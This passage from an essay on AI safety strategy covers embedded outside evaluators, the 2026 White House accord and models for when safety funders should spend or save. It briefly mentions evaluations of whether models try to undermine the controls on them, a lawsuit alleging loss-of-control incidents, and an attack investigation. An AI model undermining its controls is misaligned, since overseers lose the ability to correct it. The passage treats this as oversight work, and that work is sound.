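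This is fairly strong evidence that access to a company doesn't bring control over the pace of AI. The signatories included some of the most powerful people in the industry, and they were asking somebody else to act. But working at the companies did help them get public attention. People outside the companies had a smaller part. One forum post encouraged Americans to email their representatives in support of the letter, but warned that a staffer would probably just add a tally mark to a spreadsheet.

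The tools they asked for may also take a long time to develop, which is a reason to start on them before the main decision.

### What evaluators gained in the autumn

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for a slowdown published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought companies should start voluntarily because laws take time. He also said some kinds of coordination would need government support.

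Anthropic adopted the first proposal, the only one it could adopt on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also let in evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR had offered similar reasoning in January 2025, when it argued that testing models just before release wasn't enough. The two companies made their promises only after another 20 months and a serious incident.

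The promises then had to become detailed terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October, METR proposed that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly and say where a company had limited their access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

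METR was well placed to get these terms because it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, as the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. It could use the opportunity quickly because it already had expertise and a working relationship with Anthropic. An organisation founded in September would have had little to offer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose work with Anthropic was at an earlier stage, got much narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

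OpenAI's programme came later and fell short of its promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo and two other organisations as OpenAI's first assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

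Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much a company can still control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

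OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside teams that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, his case shows that an insider can suddenly lose a useful position.

Established evaluators gained influence in 2026 as the danger became more obvious, which counts against assuming that everyone's influence declines steadily. But the companies chose the evaluators and set the terms. OpenAI's offer shrank within about nine weeks of Altman's promise, so the best time to negotiate was probably soon after he made it, when public attention was greatest.

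### Who decided the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance.

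Independent evaluation thus went from Amodei's essay to a presidential document in 17 days. The safety community's arguments had helped make outside evaluation a ready option for AI, though the use of auditing in other industries also helped. The president and company executives signed the accord. The people who had developed the methods for testing AI influenced it mainly through ideas that others had already accepted.

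Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of progress had less success. Like Trump, China's leader, Xi Jinping, opposed it, dismissing it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Agreement among the industry's leaders was enough to get outside evaluators, but a general slowdown needed governments to agree, and the two most important ones were unwilling.

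Other parts of government have since become more active. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, is expected to compel AI executives to testify and companies to produce documents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts and regulators can demand evidence that embedded evaluators have to negotiate for, so some of the most useful openings for safety specialists may now be in government.

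Congress could still change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of other AI laws. If Congress legislates, people already advising on AI bills will be better placed to influence the law than those who planned to start in crunch time.

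The accord also leaves open what auditors must test. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed that companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Someone with a good test ready has about two months to get it into the first standards, while anyone who develops a better one in 2029 will have to persuade the companies to replace what they already use.

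## Money: how fast to spend and how much to hold back

Claim (c), the advice to hold resources back until crunch time, is strongest for money. A donor who leaves her money in an index fund will probably have more of it when she needs it, whereas an adviser who saves her influence for the right moment may lose it.

### Patient giving and the deadline

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away much later, perhaps after a century or more. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* describes the main worries about it, which are that humanity might destroy itself before the fund spends anything, or that people might become so rich that the gift does little good.

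Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for how fast to spend. It describes a household living off its savings, but it also fits a lone funder:

share of capital to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the interest rate, γ is how quickly returns diminish, and δ is how much less the funder values a benefit for each year she has to wait for it. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ. A funder who discounts the future by 2% a year should then spend 2% of her capital a year, whatever the interest rate. If she doesn't discount the future at all, there is no best schedule, because she can always do better by waiting longer.

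A deadline changes this, because a grant can help only if the funder makes it before transformative AI arrives. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, that chance works like extra impatience, and the funder adds it to δ. Ord's median is 12 years away, which corresponds to a chance of about 6% a year. A median four years away corresponds to 17%, and one two years away to 35%. With logarithmic returns, even a perfectly patient funder should spend that percentage of her remaining capital each year.

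This calculation leaves out the crunch-time claim, since it counts a dollar spent just before AI arrives as no more useful than a dollar spent today. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum advised both patient donors and those worried about urgent risks to spend more and save less, but thought the donors worried about urgent risks had slightly more reason to save. A funder deciding between spending and saving needs a model of what money can buy if it is spent early and if it is spent late.

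### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes a hypothetical funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on influence, and saves the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AI is developed, whether through personal connections or laws.

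The equations follow her money (M), research (R) and influence (I) over time. With Cook's best guesses filled in, they are:

rate of change of M = r × M − x_R − x_I

rate of change of R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

rate of change of I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are her yearly spending on research and influence. Her money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% (roughly the rate at which effective altruism's money had grown since 2015) and falls towards 8.5% (the historical return on American shares).

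Returns diminish steeply. Doubling spending on research produces only 23% more research (2^0.3 = 1.23), and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence fades at 25% a year, which halves it about every 2.8 years, but having some makes it easier to get more. The full equation for research also allows it to become cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, but Cook wasn't sure which effect was larger and left both out.

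The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, as more people tried to influence AI developers and more developers appeared. He expected it to eventually fall to 0.02, when the same influence would cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is:

S = (w × R^0.3 + (1 − w) × I^0.3)^(1 ÷ 0.3)

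The weight w is the importance of research relative to influence. The exponent of 0.3 means that each can partly replace the other. With an exponent of 1 they would be perfect substitutes, and with a very negative exponent the scarcer of the two would set the limit.

The chance of success if AI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is the same kind of curve as in Greenblatt's argument about risk, with its steepest point at S₀. The constant l sets how steep it is. (The appendix prints this equation without the "1 ÷", but includes it in a simpler version of the model.)

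Finally, the funder weights the chance of success at each date by the probability p that AI arrives then:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The 2% discount allows for other catastrophes that could make the work irrelevant. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest U, although it may not always find the best one.

### How fast the model's funder should spend

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is the increase in U compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium one and 4% in the hard one.

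| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because the post's figures are inconsistent. It gives the rate for the hard case with a 2050 median as 6.5%, about 5% and 9% in different places, and the rate for a 2040 median as about 8% and 6%. Even the lowest of these is above the community's actual spending rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% at most.

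That 3% is uncertain because it depends on how much of Open Philanthropy's money was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion committed to all its causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of this was for AI. If the true share was a twelfth, the spending rate was about 5.4% a year, which is within the recommended range.

A harder problem means spending faster if AI is close, because there is no time to save, but more slowly if AI is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, since a poorly prepared funder gains little from small improvements and may do better to save until she can afford a large one. A funder with ten times the money can aim directly for the steep part of the curve, so she should spend at a much higher rate.

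The gains in brackets are largest when AI comes early, so a donor who is unsure of the date might lean towards spending quickly. But the table doesn't show how much she would lose by spending 30% a year if AI didn't arrive until 2050. The 15% gain in the middle of the table is about what a donor would gain from having a third more money, judging by the post's figures for different budgets.

Cook later ran the model with nearly all the inputs drawn at random from a range instead of fixed at his best guesses. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these much lower rates are a fairer summary of what the model supports than 35%, because he had spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each input, and sometimes no more.

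One reader suspected a mistake in the model, because they thought it would clearly be a terrible idea to lower the standard for grants far enough to spend so fast. The model assumes there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. In practice, donors may run out of projects that do more good than harm, and a movement known for wasting money may lose support. Cook and Corlouer accept that funders were short of projects and of people to assess them, but argue that grants can create more of both.

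### Why an alarm doesn't favour hoarding

The main results assume that nobody gets a warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried adding an alarm, after which the funder knows exactly when AI will arrive. If she can spend 10% of her money in the six months after the alarm, U is 36% higher than with no alarm. If she can spend 20% over a year, U is 56% higher. The best schedule with an alarm spends more in the early years, "perhaps unexpectedly" in Cook and Corlouer's words, even though an alarm might seem like a reason to save.

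Their assumptions suggest why. They thought that money would buy little at the last minute, because panic would waste effort, companies would shut outsiders out and few people would have the access needed to do useful research. So they made returns diminish even faster after the alarm, with exponents of 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence. Saving ten times as much then produces only about 12% more last-minute research and 26% more influence. Earlier work is better preparation than saving, since doubling the research done beforehand makes last-minute research spending 23% more productive. An alarm also brings the funder closer to the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where everything she has already built has more effect.

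This result depends on the returns to late spending. In the version with random inputs, Cook used the same returns before and after the alarm, and he expected the option of spending late to lower the best early spending rate. With an exponent of 0.3, saving ten times as much buys twice as much last-minute research. If a funder could buy useful AI labour at a fixed price, the same increase in savings would buy ten times as much. Cook and Corlouer suggest setting the late returns high if takeoff is slow enough for people to use very capable AI tools. A donor therefore has to estimate how much AI labour will achieve before she can use the model to decide whether to save for it.

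Trammell also found an error in this part of the model. How spending after the alarm compares in value with spending before it depends on whether the equations measure money in dollars or in millions of dollars. For example, $100 million is entered as 100,000,000 in dollars but as 100 in millions. Raising these numbers to the powers of 0.3 and 0.05 gives spending before the alarm an advantage of about 100 to 1 in dollars but only 3 to 1 in millions. Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, because they include no spending after an alarm. It does affect the 36% and 56% figures, which are best read as showing only that a warning could be very valuable.

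A second model in the same post is closer to the idea of crunch time. The funder has a growing stock of skills, people, trust and the like, and can use it up on work whose value soon fades, which Cook and Corlouer call "crunching". If her median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, she should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first. If it is 2030, she should use up between 5% and 10%. In every case the heaviest crunching comes after the most likely arrival date. One reader found this so strange that he wondered if it refuted the model. The result follows from the assumption that the stock grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. If the community grows at Forethought's 10–25%, waiting is less attractive.

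### What has changed since 2022

In the post, published in October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community. Of this, $17 billion was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. More than half of the community's supposed reserve disappeared, and an assumption of smooth 20% annual growth doesn't account for that risk. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 emergency grants in six weeks, when hundreds of people learned that the money FTX's foundation had promised them might not come.

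The other large fortune, that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has grown. Cook put it at $8.2 billion. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he now has about $11 billion, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have roughly another $10 billion in their foundation, Good Ventures, the main funder of Coefficient Giving. Across all their causes, they gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3% of the $21 billion. They want to give away nearly all of it as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing.

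The dates in the table also need adjusting. In 2022, medians of 2030 and 2040 were eight and 18 years away. Ord's median is now 12 years away, between those two columns, while the AI Futures Project expects AI sooner than any of the columns. Shorter timelines and more money both raise the best spending rate. Slower growth in the money would lower it, though in Cook and Corlouer's tests the best rate stayed above what the community was spending.

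### More than one funder

Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track for someone who controlled the entire AI safety budget. But for a donor who controls only part of it, the best time to spend depends on when other donors spend, and they may change their plans in response to hers. He also thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

Trammell analysed a game in which two funders support the same cause and one is more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder does all the spending early on and the patient one does all of it later. The impatient funder has an advantage, because she can spend heavily at the start, knowing that the other will have to pay for everything afterwards. Trammell once guessed that a perfectly patient funder who shared a narrow cause with an equally rich funder of ordinary impatience should wait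 about fifty years before spending.

That figure doesn't apply to AI, because his game has no deadline. But the logic may, since a high chance of AI arriving soon has the same effect as impatience. A donor who expects AI in 2028 will want to pay for work now, while one who expects it in 2045 will want to save. Together they could reach a sensible mix of spending and reserves without agreeing on a forecast. But there may be no reserve if each donor assumes somebody else is holding it.

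Cook replied that a single funder was a good enough approximation, because people who fund AI safety share a goal. He had started the project thinking of a narrower field, work on the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, which had roughly one large funder. The approximation was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now, because thousands of people at AI companies have since become rich enough to be donors.

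### Paying for AI labour

Cotra has proposed using a reserve to pay for AI labor. She told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries, but that in a few years AI might do better work than most of those people. Most of the money should then, in her view, go to AI companies for the use of their models, or to the owners of chips. Wiblin described a funder that would hold billions of dollars until crunch time and then spend them incredibly quickly, which in a 12-month takeoff means within months.

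In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an AI agent cost $4 an hour, excluding training chips, and a human researcher cost $150. At those prices, $1 billion would keep about 57,000 agents running day and night for six months, or pay about 6,700 researchers for 1,000 hours each. Agents would still cost less per hour than people if their price rose 37-fold. The evidence so far is mixed on how much useful safety work the agents could do.

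In the meantime, Cotra advises continuing to check which grantees' work AI can do and tracking spending on AI labour separately. Open Philanthropy already paid for many grantees' AI subscriptions. If it expected crunch time in six years, it could then check whether its spending on AI labour was growing fast enough to be a large share of the total by then.

The biggest obstacle may be that the best models aren't for sale. A company with a long lead could keep its strongest system secret and use it to build the next one. Cotra thinks this is less likely while several companies are close together, because investors will want revenue and customers can go elsewhere. She expects outsiders to be able to buy AI labour at the start of crunch time. But if progress keeps accelerating, a small lead can turn into a large one, and the leader may stop selling. A donor with a reserve would then do better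 to spend it early in crunch time than to save it for the most capable models.

Funders can also be unable to buy access to AI models while companies are still competing for customers. A billion dollars would not have lifted the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, or the limits the company put on its strongest model's abilities in AI research. A funder might therefore need to negotiate special access for safety work in advance.

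Even a willing company might charge too much, because it can't train its next model on chips that are serving outside customers, and in crunch time it may value that training very highly.

Funders can also be too slow. Cotra's worry about layers of approval would mostly disappear if AI had already automated grantmaking, since a team of 45 could then do the work of 1,000. The problem would be harder to avoid if AI were excellent at mathematics or some kinds of manufacturing but still made terrible mistakes when assessing grants, because people would still have to approve everything.

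One solution is to let somebody else hold the money. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today, and that if the recipients invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. Similarly, a funder could give a trusted safety organisation a reserve now and let it spend the money on AI labour when its own researchers judged that the time was right. They would probably notice sooner than a foundation's board. The researchers might spend the reserve on a false alarm, but the funder could limit the damage by agreeing with them beforehand how much they could spend in response to each warning sign.

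### Hedging the price of computing

To cope with high prices, Cotra suggests owning assets that rise with them, such as shares in Nvidia or other companies exposed to AI. If computing becomes five times as expensive, a cash reserve buys a fifth as much computing as before. If the shares also rise fivefold, a reserve held entirely in shares buys as much as before, and one split equally between cash and shares buys 60% as much. If the shares only double, a reserve held entirely in shares buys 40% as much.

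A more direct hedge is to own the chips, rent them to businesses in ordinary times and use them for safety work in crunch time. The owner avoids the price rise, but she still needs an AI company's agreement to run its latest models on her chips. Without that agreement, she would have to use freely available models, which may be less capable.

Shares in AI companies are a better way to hold money meant for computing than money meant for salaries. If the shares fell by 70%, computing would probably become cheaper too, but researchers would still need their full salaries. A donor who profits from AI companies may also seem less independent when funding their critics. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. According to Forbes India, they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and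 hoped to dispel the impression of a conflict of interest.

### How large a reserve

A rough formula brings these considerations together. Suppose returns are logarithmic both now and in crunch time. Let p be the probability that the reserve turns out to be usable, and k the importance of late spending relative to early spending. Then

share to hold back = pk ÷ (1 + pk)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the window lasts long enough, a 60% chance of recognising it in time and a 60% chance of being able to buy good models at an affordable price. Then p, the probability that all three hold, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The share to hold back is 15% if late spending is as important as early spending, 35% if it is three times as important and 64% if it is ten times as important. Negotiating access in advance raises p, which justifies a larger reserve.

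These shares apply to the whole field's money, because returns diminish with total spending by all donors. If other donors are already going to provide more than 35% of the field's total during crunch time, a donor who accepts the middle estimate should spend all of her money now. A great deal of new money may be coming.

### What donors did in 2026

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but the projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, from Spear's, cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In *How AI giants will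 reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the two share sales to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

By November, non-profits were preparing to expand. Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At Forbes' earlier estimate of $15.5 billion each, the founders' pledges would be worth $86.8 billion. But Ben Morton Wright, who advises large donors, told Spear's that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed".

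Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours both AI safety and global health. Even 5% of Berger's $40 billion would give safety $2 billion a year, 25 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, already has a fortune but has been slow to spend it. In March it promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year, up from $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That is still less than 1% of its stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It has also committed $25 billion without giving a timeline. Only part of the money is for safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B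 Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes health as a major focus, and an "AI resilience" programme that covers young users and biological threats as well as safer models. The foundation was still looking for an executive director, so it might have struggled to respond to a sudden crunch.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures chose to give faster, promising in November another $3.5 billion to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. This brought the total for 2026–2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they expect other donors to start giving soon, so money does more good now than it will when there is more of it. Grantees also need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums.

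Reid was writing about global health, but both reasons apply to AI safety. If billions arrive in 2028, safety organisations will need managers and good projects ready to spend the money well, and today's donors can pay for that preparation. This seems to be the purpose of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September. It calls for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns". Forethought advises funders to favour dates nearer 2035, partly because this preparation is needed.

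Relying on the new donors has its own risks. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on the value of those companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and much of the next wave of money will come from AI shares. This is partly a hedge, since the money will be most plentiful when AI is doing well, which is probably when the danger is closest. But a crash could leave organisations unable to pay their staff, and if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the crucial period may come before the new foundations have hired anyone to spend the money.

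New wealth from AI will not automatically be held in reserve to pay for AI labour. In October, the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it would receive future equity from Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity investments, which will pay for mosquito nets if the investments do well (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).
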